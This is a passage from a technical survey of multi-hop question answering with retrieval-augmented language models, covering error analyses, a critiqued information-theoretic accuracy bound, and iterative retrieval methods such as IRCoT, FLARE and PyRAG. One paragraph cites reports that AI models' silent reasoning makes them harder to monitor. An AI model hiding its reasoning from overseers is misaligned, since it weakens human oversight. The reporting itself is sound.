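Guo and colleagues built such graphs for Llama-3 8B on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each. Graphs for correct answers had longer chains of influence, more arrows per token, and influence spread over more tokens. Graphs for incorrect answers were shallow and fragmented and tended to run through a single hub. Correct answers drew more on the middle layers, roughly the 8th to the 18th, where the model combines information from different tokens,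 while incorrect answers drew more on the early layers. Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences in graph structure.

This comparison shows only a correlation, and missing evidence could explain it. The model received a fixed number of retrieved passages for each question, and Guo and colleagues sorted the answers only by whether they were correct. Some of the wrong answers probably came from prompts that lacked a needed fact, and a model with one fact out of two has fewer facts to connect. Differences in question difficulty could also explain the correlation.

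Guo and colleagues next tested distractors more directly by pairing 667 MuSiQue questions with contexts that mixed supporting and non-supporting passages. They measured how much influence flowed between groups of tokens. When the model answered correctly, more influence flowed among the question's own tokens, especially in the first eight layers. When it answered wrongly, more flowed directly from the question to answer words that match the retrieved text. They interpret this as a shortcut in which the model connects the question to a passage that resembles it before working out what the question requires.

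To test this interpretation, they changed the attention weights while the model was running. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved text. In the higher layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated answer by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667.

The intervention is better evidence of a cause than the graphs are, because it altered the computation and the answers changed. But Guo and colleagues made all three changes together, so the result can't show which one helped, and they measured the gain on the same model and kind of question that had suggested the changes. Tracing can show what influenced an answer, but because it freezes the attention weights, it can't explain why the model attended to a distractor. Most of the errors also remained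 after the intervention, so if the shortcut causes them, these adjustments did not remove it.

### Memory in place of the documents

A model may also give an answer it learned in training when the documents contradict it. If a company has changed its chief executive since the model was trained, the model may answer with the old name even though the new one is in the prompt. In a two-hop question, a mistake like this about the bridge entity makes the second step go wrong too.

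The direct way to test whether a model's memory causes these mistakes is to give it documents that contradict that memory. Joren and colleagues describe a study in which Xie and colleagues did this by replacing a name in a passage with a wrong one, or by having a language model write a passage supporting the wrong name. Neither Joren and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran such a test, so their error rates don't separate mistakes caused by memory from other mistakes.

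Some indirect evidence suggests that stale memory is a minor cause, at least in larger models. Joren and colleagues also used FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, and supplied web pages chosen to support the current answers. With sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each answered 89.1% of FreshQA questions correctly, compared with 83.4% on MuSiQue. If these models often relied on outdated facts from memory, they should have done worst on FreshQA. The comparison is weak, though, because every MuSiQue question needs several hops, which makes that set harder regardless of stale memory.

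A model's memory can also hide a failure to combine facts. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages describe the game and mention that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to connect the two. When Huang and colleagues removed the gold document for the first hop from MuSiQue prompts, accuracy fell but stayed fairly high. Some of the correct answers must have come from memory, or from a guess that the remaining passages made easy.

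Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out answers from memory by removing all the documents, and accuracy on MuSiQue dropped to between 0% and 1.8%. But their prompt told the models to use only the documents and let them mark a question as unanswerable, so a model that knew the answer but followed the instructions would have scored zero too. NeoQA guards against memorized answers better because its events are invented. Models given only its gold documents chose the right option for 63% to 72% of the questions.

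### Facts found but not linked

In one example from Guo and colleagues, the question is which character the singer who performed "May We All" with Florida Georgia Line plays in the film *Country Strong*. Llama-3 8B wrote that the singer is Tim McGraw and that he appears in the film, but then gave "Tim McGraw" as its final answer instead of the character, James Canter. It had found the bridge entity but did not complete the second step until after the change to its attention weights.

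Here the model wrote the bridge entity down. When it has to answer at once, it must instead work out the bridge entity and use it within a single pass through its layers, and it can't begin the second lookup until it has finished the first. In 2023, Ofir Press and others called the resulting pattern the "compositionality gap", in which a model answers each step correctly on its own but gets the combined question wrong.

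Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how this happens with facts a model knows from training. They generated 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The performer is John Lennon, the bridge entity, and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded prompts that a model could complete from only part of the wording, for example by answering "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". From the rest, they selected two groups for each of six models, one of prompts the model completed correctly and one of prompts it got wrong despite getting each hop right separately.

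To find out when a model identifies the bridge entity, the intermediate answer in a multi-step question, researchers copied the vector for the last word of "the performer of Imagine" from a given layer. They inserted it into a second prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the text. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the vector already encoded his identity. This succeeded in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly with vectors from early layers. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, for prompts that it completed correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9.

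This order creates a bottleneck because the model's knowledge is spread over its layers. Suppose the fact that John Lennon married Yoko Ono is available mainly in the lower layers. If the model identifies Lennon only after those layers have run, the remaining layers may be unable to look up his wife. In the failed cases, the models generally did identify the bridge entity later.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and running the model from there, so that the unfinished computation passed through some layers a second time. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which word's vector they moved. They counted a failure as repaired if any choice of the two layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model offers 496 such choices, so some of the successes may be luck, and the method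 isn't a practical way to answer questions. Still, the model could have answered many of the failed questions if it had had more layers left after finding the bridge entity.

Writing the bridge entity down has much the same effect. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of its input, so every layer can use it when computing the next token.

When the documents are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall the second fact, but the order of the steps probably matters in the same way. No layer can pick out the Mack Rides passage as important until an earlier layer has identified Mack Rides as the builder of Lost Gravity. Chain-of-thought helps in this setting. Huang and colleagues gave models the full set of MuSiQue documents and compared immediate answers with answers after written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 36.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36.4% to 44.6% for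 Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 37.1% to 39.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. All three models still got more than half the answers wrong, so a lack of room to write out their reasoning was not their only problem.

The models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do much more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with mathematics problems. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems by reading their reasoning are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes, while the hardest that any earlier model in the test could solve take those students about 6 minutes.

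A model that can do that much silently can very likely link Lost Gravity to Mack Rides and Mack Rides to Germany without writing down the middle step. But the maths results don't show how well it would do with a long prompt, because a competition problem states everything the solver needs in a few lines, while a RAG system may place the Mack Rides passage in the middle of many distractor passages.

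## Why does accuracy fall as questions need more steps?

A system that handles each step well can still get long questions wrong, because a chain fails if any one of its steps fails. Suppose that at each hop a system has a 0.9 probability of finding the right passage and, once it has, a 0.9 probability of reading the right fact from it. Each hop then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and if hops are independent, a question of $n$ hops succeeds with probability $0.81^n$. That gives 0.66 for the two hops of the Lost Gravity question. Asking for the capital of the country that Lost Gravity comes from adds a third hop and lowers the probability to 0.53, and a fourth hop would lower it to 0.43. To answer 90% of four-hop questions correctly, a system would have to complete each hop 97.4% of the time.

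Multiplying one fixed success rate is a simplification. If $S_k$ is the event that step $k$ succeeds, the probability that all $n$ steps succeed is exactly

$$\Pr(S_1,\dots,S_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\Pr(S_k\mid S_1,\dots,S_{k-1})$$

where each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. The estimate of 0.53 also assumes that every factor is 0.81, whatever the question and however many steps came before.

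### How well the multiplication predicts

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking this. The researchers wrote 967 four-hop questions and recorded the correct answer to every hop. One question requires a model to identify who wrote *Candida* (Bernard Shaw) and his country (Ireland), work out how many committees of three 7 candidates can form (35), and name the Irish party that began 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael). The models chose among four options and had no documents, so the test measures recall and arithmetic rather than reading. The researchers scored the models on the whole questions and on each hop separately, with the correct answers to the earlier hops filled in. The middle column below is the product of the four separate scores.

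| Correct answers (%) | Product of the four hops | Whole question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, chain-of-thought | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, immediate answer | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain-of-thought | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, immediate answer | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain-of-thought | 65.4 | 72.6 |

The product is close to the actual accuracy but always slightly below it. Lucky guesses could account for the difference, since a model that makes a mistake along the way still has a one-in-four chance of picking the right option. But the two figures are close partly because errors cancel out. Averaged over the models, immediate answers were right only about 60% of the time on questions where the model had got all four hops right separately. Models often failed to combine facts they knew, but this was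 offset by other questions they got right despite missing a hop.

Gu and colleagues also had the models carry their own answers forward from hop to hop. When the models answered immediately, their error rate on the fourth hop was 33.0%, 4.7 points higher than when they received the correct earlier answers. Most of the errors on the fourth hop therefore came from that hop itself rather than from earlier mistakes.

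Success rates also differ between questions. Suppose each hop succeeds 95% of the time on half the questions and 67% of the time on the other half. The average per hop is still 81%, but the average success rate over three hops is 58% instead of 53%, because successes cluster on the easy questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to overlook both gold documents on the same questions, which suggests this kind of clustering.

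A model can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) asked a model which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. One paragraph described Greenfield as the seat of Hancock County, and the model answered "Hancock County". When they asked the same model where Dismore was born, it said the question was unanswerable. It had matched the word "county" and skipped the first step, finding his birthplace. Annotators who read the reasoning of six models for *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) also found correct answers that followed flawed reasoning. *REALHOP* (2026) describes a way to check for this by deleting the evidence for one step and seeing whether the answer changes.

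Finally, models can recover from errors. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest follow easily from the text around them. They therefore criticise the well-known argument that long outputs are bound to fail because a 1% error rate per token leaves only a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens right. Errors on the tokens that depend on distant context often differ between attempts, so a majority vote over several attempts can remove them. This voting raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points.

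The argument, which draws on other people's results and was not tested directly, is less reassuring for multi-step questions. Each hop is one of the few decisions that matter, so a question with more hops has more of them. Voting doesn't help when every attempt lacks the same fact, and a model that picks the wrong bridge entity can go on to write fluently about the wrong company.

### A proposed limit on single-pass reasoning

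Compounding alone would make accuracy decline gradually. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning*, argue that accuracy also collapses past a threshold. They consider a model that answers in one pass, meaning one call and one output, using only the documents in its prompt.

Their argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An answer that is equally likely to be any of 16 names has an entropy of 4 bits, because four yes/no questions are enough to settle it. An answer that is certain has an entropy of zero. Let $A$ be the correct answer, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of possible answers, $Q$ the question, $X$ the documents and $Y$ everything the model writes. Wan and colleagues define the task's demand as $\beta=H(A\mid Q,X)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and documents are known, and the model's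 capacity as $C=H(Y)$, the entropy of its output. Their theorem is that the accuracy $a$ must satisfy

$$h(a)+(1-a)\log_2(|\mathcal{A}|-1)\;\ge\;\beta-C$$

where $h(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability $a$, which is at most 1 bit.

The proof starts from the fact that an output can't provide more information about the answer than its own entropy, so at least $\beta-C$ bits of uncertainty remain after the model has written $Y$. It then uses Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty is compatible with a given accuracy. Learning whether the model's answer is correct takes at most $h(a)$ bits. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $1-a$, identifying the correct answer among the other $|\mathcal{A}|-1$ candidates takes at most $\log_2(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ more. The remaining uncertainty can't exceed the total, which is the left side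 of the inequality.

If all candidates are equally likely, the demand is $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ and the theorem simplifies to

$$a\le\min\left\{1,\frac{C+1}{\beta}\right\}$$

Wan and colleagues call the result the "Accuracy Cliff", though the name exaggerates how suddenly the limit on accuracy falls. The limit is 100% until demand reaches $C+1$, then declines gradually. It is 91% when demand is 10% above that threshold and 50% when demand is twice the threshold.

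To apply this to questions with $h$ hops and a context of $L$ tokens, they need a formula for demand, and they propose

$$\beta(h,L)=\beta_0+\alpha L\gamma^{h-1}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a fixed term for reading the question, $\alpha$ is the amount each token of context adds, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each extra hop multiplies that amount. They chose this form by intuition and did not derive it from the theorem, but it predicts that a long context should hurt more when the question has more hops.

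### The benchmark

To test the prediction, Wan and colleagues generated 7,200 questions about invented people and companies, so that no model could answer from memory. They generated 300 questions for each combination of hop count, from one to four, and context length, with six lengths from 500 to 10,000 tokens. Each context contains the needed facts, many look-alike statements and unrelated filler. For a fact such as "Frank Herbert wrote *Dune*", a look-alike would be "Isaac Asimov wrote *Foundation*". They also placed the facts out of order, so that for a four-hop question the first fact the model needs appears last in the context.

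They ran two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. These are the F1 scores of Qwen3-14B with chain-of-thought, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Hops | 500 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Question depth and context length each do little harm alone, but together they lower the score from 1.00 to 0.09. Requiring four hops in a short context lowers it by 2 points, and a long context lowers it by 4 points on a one-hop question. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, falling from 0.94 to 0.09 on four-hop questions. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-14B scored only 0.26 on four-hop questions, even at 500 tokens.

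The decline is much steeper than multiplying the one-hop score would predict. At 10,000 tokens, a single hop scores 0.96, which predicts 0.85 for four hops, but the actual four-hop score is 0.09. Each hop would have to succeed only about 55% of the time to produce that score, so a hop inside a chain is much harder than the same kind of hop alone. At least part of the added difficulty comes from how Wan and colleagues built the contexts, which gives a four-hop question 2.8 times as many look-alike statements as a one-hop question at the same context length. The scattered order of the facts also adds difficulty, as does any weakness of the model in particular parts of the prompt. Because the benchmark varies depth and noise together, it can't fully separate their effects.

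### Splitting the question with InfoQA

Wan and colleagues conclude that a model should spread the work over several calls, and they built a system called InfoQA to do so. Their example question asks when a movie's lead actor was born, and identifies the movie only as one directed by the author of *Dune*. InfoQA first gives the model the documents and a one-hop question, "who wrote *Dune*?" It then puts the answer into the original question, which now asks about the movie "directed by Frank Herbert", and calls the model again. (The example is only an illustration, since Herbert didn't direct the film.) Between calls, InfoQA discards the model's reasoning and keeps only the rewritten question, so the prompt doesn't grow as the chain gets longer.

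With Qwen3-14B, InfoQA averaged 0.86 on questions of two to four hops, compared with 0.73 for chain-of-thought. A majority vote over five chain-of-thought answers reached 0.75, so the extra calls alone don't explain the gain. Both methods averaged 0.98 at 500 tokens, and the gap was largest at 8,000 tokens, where InfoQA scored 0.76 and chain-of-thought 0.43. With Qwen3-8B, InfoQA averaged 0.74 and chain-of-thought 0.65. InfoQA's accuracy also declined, and it scored only 0.30 on four-hop questions at 10,000 tokens. According to Wan and colleagues, most remaining errors come from the rewriting, which sometimes drops a detail such as a date restriction and leads the chain to the wrong entity.

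They also removed each component in turn. Keeping all the earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered the average from 0.86 to 0.78. Removing the splitting lowered it to 0.65, but this comparison is hard to trust because the version without splitting averaged 0.61 on one-hop questions, where there is nothing to split and ordinary chain-of-thought scored 0.98. Something else about that version must have made it worse.

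Splitting a question also lets a system do more computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tried to remove that advantage by giving a single call and several multi-call designs the same limit on reasoning tokens. They tested them on four-hop MuSiQue questions and on FRAMES, another multi-step benchmark. The multi-call design closest to InfoQA plans the steps, works through them in order and combines the results. With a 1,000-token limit, it averaged 0.379 across four models and both benchmarks, compared with 0.418 for the single call. The single call kept a similar lead at 10,000 tokens.

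Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a text can't add information about the answer. A summary passed from one step to the next can therefore only lose evidence. But the theorem assumes ideal readers, and real models don't use everything in their prompts. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context tokens with random ones, the multi-call design did better than the single call. When they instead added distractor sentences on similar topics, the single call stayed ahead by a smaller margin. Unlike their design, InfoQA discards old reasoning and gives every call the full documents again, which may be why it gains more from splitting the work across calls. Wan and colleagues did not match the amount of computation, so it is unclear how much of InfoQA's gain would remain if they had.

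### Does the theorem explain the decline?

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to these scores in the way Wan and colleagues use it. Its demand term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and documents are known. If the documents determine the answer, as a question-answering benchmark intends, that uncertainty is zero for every question, regardless of hops or length. The right side of the inequality then becomes $-C$, so every accuracy from 0 to 1 satisfies it.

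Wan and colleagues derive a positive demand by assuming that similar statements leave the candidate answers about equally likely. That may describe a confused model, but conditional entropy depends on what the documents imply, not on how hard they are to read. For example, the statement that Isaac Asimov wrote *Foundation* doesn't make any film a more likely answer to a question about Frank Herbert's book.

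Sometimes the documents leave an answer open. For example, the sample look-alike "Frank Herbert wrote *Dune Messiah*" could make "the book written by Frank Herbert" ambiguous. Demand is then above zero, but a larger output capacity would not help. The model sees only the question and the documents, so if it has no relevant memories, nothing it writes can add information about which answer is correct. Capacity therefore makes no difference in either case.

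The amounts of information don't fit this explanation either. Picking one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could in principle convey up to 16.6 bits per token, or about 68,000 bits within the 4,096 tokens that Wan and colleagues allowed.

Demand in the experiments is a fitted quantity. The values of $\alpha$, $\beta_0$, $\gamma$ and $C$ are those that bring the curve closest to the scores. For Qwen3-14B with chain-of-thought, they are $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta_0=0$, $\gamma=2.076$ and $C=131$, so each extra hop roughly doubles the demand. The curve differs from the scores by 0.032 on average, which is a good fit for 24 data points. For four hops at 10,000 tokens, the demand is about 895 and the predicted score is 132/895, or 0.15, compared with a measured score of 0.09.

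For two hops at the same length, however, the curve gives 0.64 and the model scored 0.76, so the curve isn't a true upper bound. It runs through the middle of the data because the fitting procedure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. The fitted capacity isn't a number of bits either, because doubling $\alpha$, $\beta_0$ and $C+1$ together leaves every prediction unchanged. The scores can determine only the ratios between them.

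In their appendix, Wan and colleagues write that removing distractors nearly eliminates the effect of extra hops, with $\gamma$ falling to 1.05, and conclude that the compounding comes mainly from noise and much less from depth. But the results behind this claim probably come from InfoQA without decomposition. Their row is labeled "w/o D.", which has that meaning in the main results, and the fitted values predict 0.39 for two hops at 10,000 tokens, exactly what that version scored. The published code, KaiyangWan's *InfoQA*, has scripts for removing decomposition and for removing pruning, but none for removing distractors. The low $\gamma$ probably arises because this version already did badly on long one-hop questions and so had less accuracy to lose from extra hops.

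The pattern in the scores holds despite these objections. Depth and noise multiply each other's effects, and $\beta(h,L)$ summarizes how they did so for two small models on one benchmark.

### Depth and noise in other tests

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) tested how irrelevant information affects accuracy when the number of steps stays the same. LLaMA2-7B was given a two-step chain of facts with invented names, such as one linking a species to its genus and the genus to its family, and asked for the species' family. Adding one unrelated chain of the same form halved the probability of the correct answer, about what one would expect if the model picked between the two chains at random.

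Distractors lower the scores of stronger models less. Yun and colleagues rewrote MuSiQue passages around invented facts, then added false chains that branch off from the true one at different hops. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the invented facts lowered exact match by 8.2 points, so some of the original score probably came from memory. The false chains lowered it less, from 50.9% to 47.7%. With both changes, the model's F1 was 55.6 on two-hop questions, 55.0 on three-hop questions and 46.5 on four-hop questions. Here too, questions with more hops had more false chains.

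*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning turned off, increasing the number of hops while keeping the number of false chains at 16. All the models answered at least 94% of questions correctly with up to three hops. If six hops were equivalent to two sets of three, they should have scored about 88% at that depth. Kimi scored 29%, and the other two did no better than chance. Longer chains also make prompts longer, but such a steep drop suggests that depth alone can make a model fail abruptly when it can't write out its reasoning.

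Models that can write out their reasoning stay accurate over more steps. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on yes/no questions that required chains of deductions. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 10 steps for most models. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to 16 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped between 14 and 16 and was close to chance at 22. Prompts got longer as the chains did, but stayed well within each model's length limit.

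Newer models can also handle far more text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on contexts of a million characters, many times longer than the longest that Wan and colleagues used, and counted an answer only if the model also identified the evidence for it. The model scored 100% on one-hop questions and 93% on two-hop questions. The Qwen models' accuracy had only begun to fall at two hops, so this result doesn't show how such a model would do with four.

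*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests recent models from six laboratories on questions of up to five hops. Without added noise, all six answered every two-hop question correctly. When noise buried the evidence, they still scored between 91.7% and 100% on two-hop questions, but Anthropic's Fable got only 68.0% of the four-hop questions and 71.4% of the five-hop ones. The number of hops is only a rough measure of difficulty, as the slightly higher five-hop score illustrates. The benchmark's designers assigned each question its number of hops and did not show that a model needs that many steps to find the answer.

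## How can reasoning steps guide the next search?

Interleaved retrieval works around the missing bridge entity by having the model reason briefly before each new search. Khot and colleagues built the best-known such system, IRCoT, in 2022, and many later methods try to fix weaknesses in its loop.

### IRCoT on the Lost Gravity question

IRCoT needs no training. It uses a BM25 search engine, a language model, and a prompt with up to 15 worked examples, each with a question, some paragraphs and a short chain of reasoning. Like single-shot retrieval, it starts by searching with the question, and it collects between two and eight paragraphs. For the Lost Gravity question, these include the article on the roller coaster.

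The model reads the paragraphs and starts writing its reasoning. It may write several sentences, but IRCoT keeps only the first, because the system has not yet searched for evidence for the others. Here the first sentence is "The Lost Gravity (roller coaster) was manufactured by Mack Rides." Khot and colleagues wrote this chain by hand as a worked example, so it shows how the loop should go and is not a recorded run.

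The sentence then becomes the next query. Because this query contains the company's name, BM25 can now rank the Mack Rides article highly. IRCoT adds the new paragraphs to the old ones, and the model writes that Mack Rides is a German company. IRCoT searches with this sentence too, although the paragraphs already contain the necessary evidence. The model's third sentence gives Germany as the answer, and the phrase "answer is:" ends the loop. If that phrase never appears, the loop ends after eight steps.

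A two-hop question has now taken three searches and three calls to the model. IRCoT then makes one more call, giving the paragraphs it collected, up to 15, to a separate reader, which is the same model with a fresh prompt. The reader doesn't use the chain from the loop and reasons from the beginning. Taking the answer straight from the loop would save a call, but GPT-3's F1 on MuSiQue was 31.5 that way, compared with 36.5 with the reader. One likely reason is that the model wrote its early sentences before the later paragraphs were retrieved, while the reader gets all of them at once.

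These are the results with GPT-3, in a version that OpenAI has since withdrawn:

| | Recall gain over one search (points) | F1, no search | F1, one search | F1, IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.6 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 | 25.2 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
| IIRC | 21.2 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

On the first three datasets, F1 rose by 7.1, 13.2 and 7.1 points, or about six points for every ten points gained in recall. Both systems could return at most 15 paragraphs, so IRCoT's gains did not come simply from collecting more text. Khot and colleagues checked GPT-3's reasoning by hand on 40 questions from each dataset. Compared with one search, IRCoT halved the number of reasoning chains with a factual error on HotpotQA and cut it by 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

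On IIRC, a recall gain of 21.2 points barely changed GPT-3's F1. Khot and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3 already knowing the relevant facts, since it scored about as well without any search. However, the no-search score doesn't measure memory alone, because every IIRC question comes with a main passage, which stayed in the prompt even without search. Flan-T5-XXL, a much smaller model that presumably knew less, gained 2.5 points of F1 from a recall gain of 10.2 points, which weakly supports the explanation.

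### Other ways to run the loop

Mishra and colleagues describe these systems as a loop over a working memory. At each step the model chooses to search, reason, use another tool or stop, and a step limit ensures that the loop ends. Published designs differ mainly in what triggers a search, what the query is, what stays in the prompt and what ends the loop.

Ofir Press and others introduced Self-Ask in the same work where they named the compositionality gap. The model writes follow-up questions, such as "Who manufactured Lost Gravity?", and the system searches with each one. The model answers the follow-up from the results, then either asks another or answers the original question. In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023) ran a version that keeps every retrieved passage before the question.

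*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the model more freedom by letting it alternate free-form thoughts with actions, and adds the result of each action to the prompt. One action opens a Wikipedia page by name and returns its first five sentences, or five similar names if no such page exists. Another finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and a third submits the answer. After a failed search, the model can write a thought about what went wrong and try another name.

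Using Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, ReAct answered 27.4% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought without documents. Yao and colleagues deliberately made the search tool weaker than a modern retriever, so the comparison does not show that searching is useless. They examined 50 wrong answers from each method by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

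IRCoT's query is the sentence the model has just written, which may not mention what the next sentence needs. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced, drafts the next sentence first and searches only if the model seems unsure of it. Let $\hat s_t$ be the draft, $x$ the question, $y_{<t}$ the text written so far and $D_{q_t}$ the passages that query $q_t$ returns. The sentence that FLARE keeps is

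$$y_t=\begin{cases}\hat s_t & \text{if every token of } \hat s_t \text{ has probability} \ge \theta\\[2pt] \mathrm{LM}([D_{q_t},x,y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the second line means that the model writes the sentence again with the passages in its prompt. Setting $\theta$ to 0 turns searching off, and setting it to 1 triggers a search for every sentence.

A draft that contains an error can make a misleading search query. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. Searching with that sentence could return more text about Pennsylvania. FLARE therefore either deletes the low-probability words from the query or has another model turn them into a question, such as which university Biden attended. On 2WikiMultihopQA, deleting them raised exact match from 48.8% to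 51.0%.

For the Lost Gravity question, suppose the model drafts "Mack Rides is a Dutch company" and gives "Dutch" a low probability. FLARE would drop that word, search for "Mack Rides is a company", and probably find the right article. If the model were confident about "Dutch", FLARE would not search, and the error would remain in the answer. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

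ITER-RETGEN, which Shao and colleagues proposed, lets the model finish an answer from the first search, then searches again with the question and that whole answer. In their example, the question asks for the height of the player who won the 2015 AFL Rising Star award, an Australian football prize. The first search finds that Jesse Hogan won it, and the model adds a height of 198 cm that is not in the passage. The second search finds an article about Hogan, and the model corrects his height to 195 cm. The model rewrites the whole answer each time, whereas Retrieval-Augmented Thoughts, which the next section covers, revises a finished draft one step at a time.

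| | What triggers a search | The query | What stays in the prompt | What ends the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | Each new sentence | The sentence just written | All paragraphs, up to 15, and the chain so far | "answer is:", or eight steps |
| Self-Ask | A follow-up question from the model | That follow-up question | All passages and earlier follow-ups | No more follow-up questions |
| ReAct | A search action from the model | A page name or phrase | All thoughts, actions and results | A "finish" action, or seven steps on HotpotQA |
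| FLARE | A low-probability token in the draft | The draft without its doubtful words, or a question about them | The latest passages and the text so far | The end of the answer |
| ITER-RETGEN | Each new round | The question and the whole previous answer | The latest passages | A fixed number of rounds |

Discarding old passages, as FLARE and ITER-RETGEN do, keeps the prompt short but can lose evidence. Jiang and colleagues tested two search queries on 2WikiMultihopQA, discarding earlier passages in both cases. Exact match was 39.0% when they searched with the previous sentence and 48.8% when they searched with the next one. They suspect that the two sentences often concern different entities. If a question compares two films, for example, a sentence about the first film's director does not help to find the second film. IRCoT itself would probably be less affected, because it keeps the paragraphs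 from its first search, whose query names both films.

The ranking of these loops varies between tests. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, a Self-Ask-style method scored 47.8%, while an IRCoT-style method scored 39.0%, about the same as a single search. Shao and colleagues found that ITER-RETGEN did better than Self-Ask on HotpotQA, where a language model judged 71.2% of ITER-RETGEN's answers correct after two rounds, against 64.8% for Self-Ask. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, Self-Ask scored slightly higher, with 42.9% against 41.0%. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested IRCoT with two models in *Reasoning in Trees*. With GPT-4o-mini, IRCoT scored 32.0% exact match on MuSiQue, against 19.0% for plain RAG. With Qwen2.5-14B, it scored below plain RAG on all three datasets, with 20.5% against 24.5% on MuSiQue.

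A weak model does not fully explain that last result, since Khot and colleagues saw gains with models as small as 0.7 billion parameters. Each team reimplemented the other teams' methods with its own prompts, retriever and document collection, and those choices can easily affect results as much as the design of the loop.

### PyRAG and the chain as a program

All of these methods store intermediate answers only as words in a growing text. In *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the chain hard to control or check. In their example, a search agent is asked whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, and it looks up Henry II of England by mistake. Their system, PyRAG, writes the chain as a Python program.

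PyRAG uses a language model in three roles. A decomposer splits the question into sub-questions that each need one search, a planner turns them into a program, and an answerer reads passages and replies with a short phrase. The program can call two functions. `retrieve` runs a search and returns passages, and `answer` passes a question and some passages to the answerer. For the Lost Gravity question, a program in PyRAG's format would look like this:

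```python
docs1 = retrieve("Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?")
maker = answer("Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?", docs1)

docs2 = retrieve(f"In what country is {maker}?")
country = answer(f"In what country is {maker}?", docs2)

final_answer = answer(
    f"Given: {maker} manufactured Lost Gravity, {maker} is in {country}. "
    "Answer the question: In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?"
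)
```

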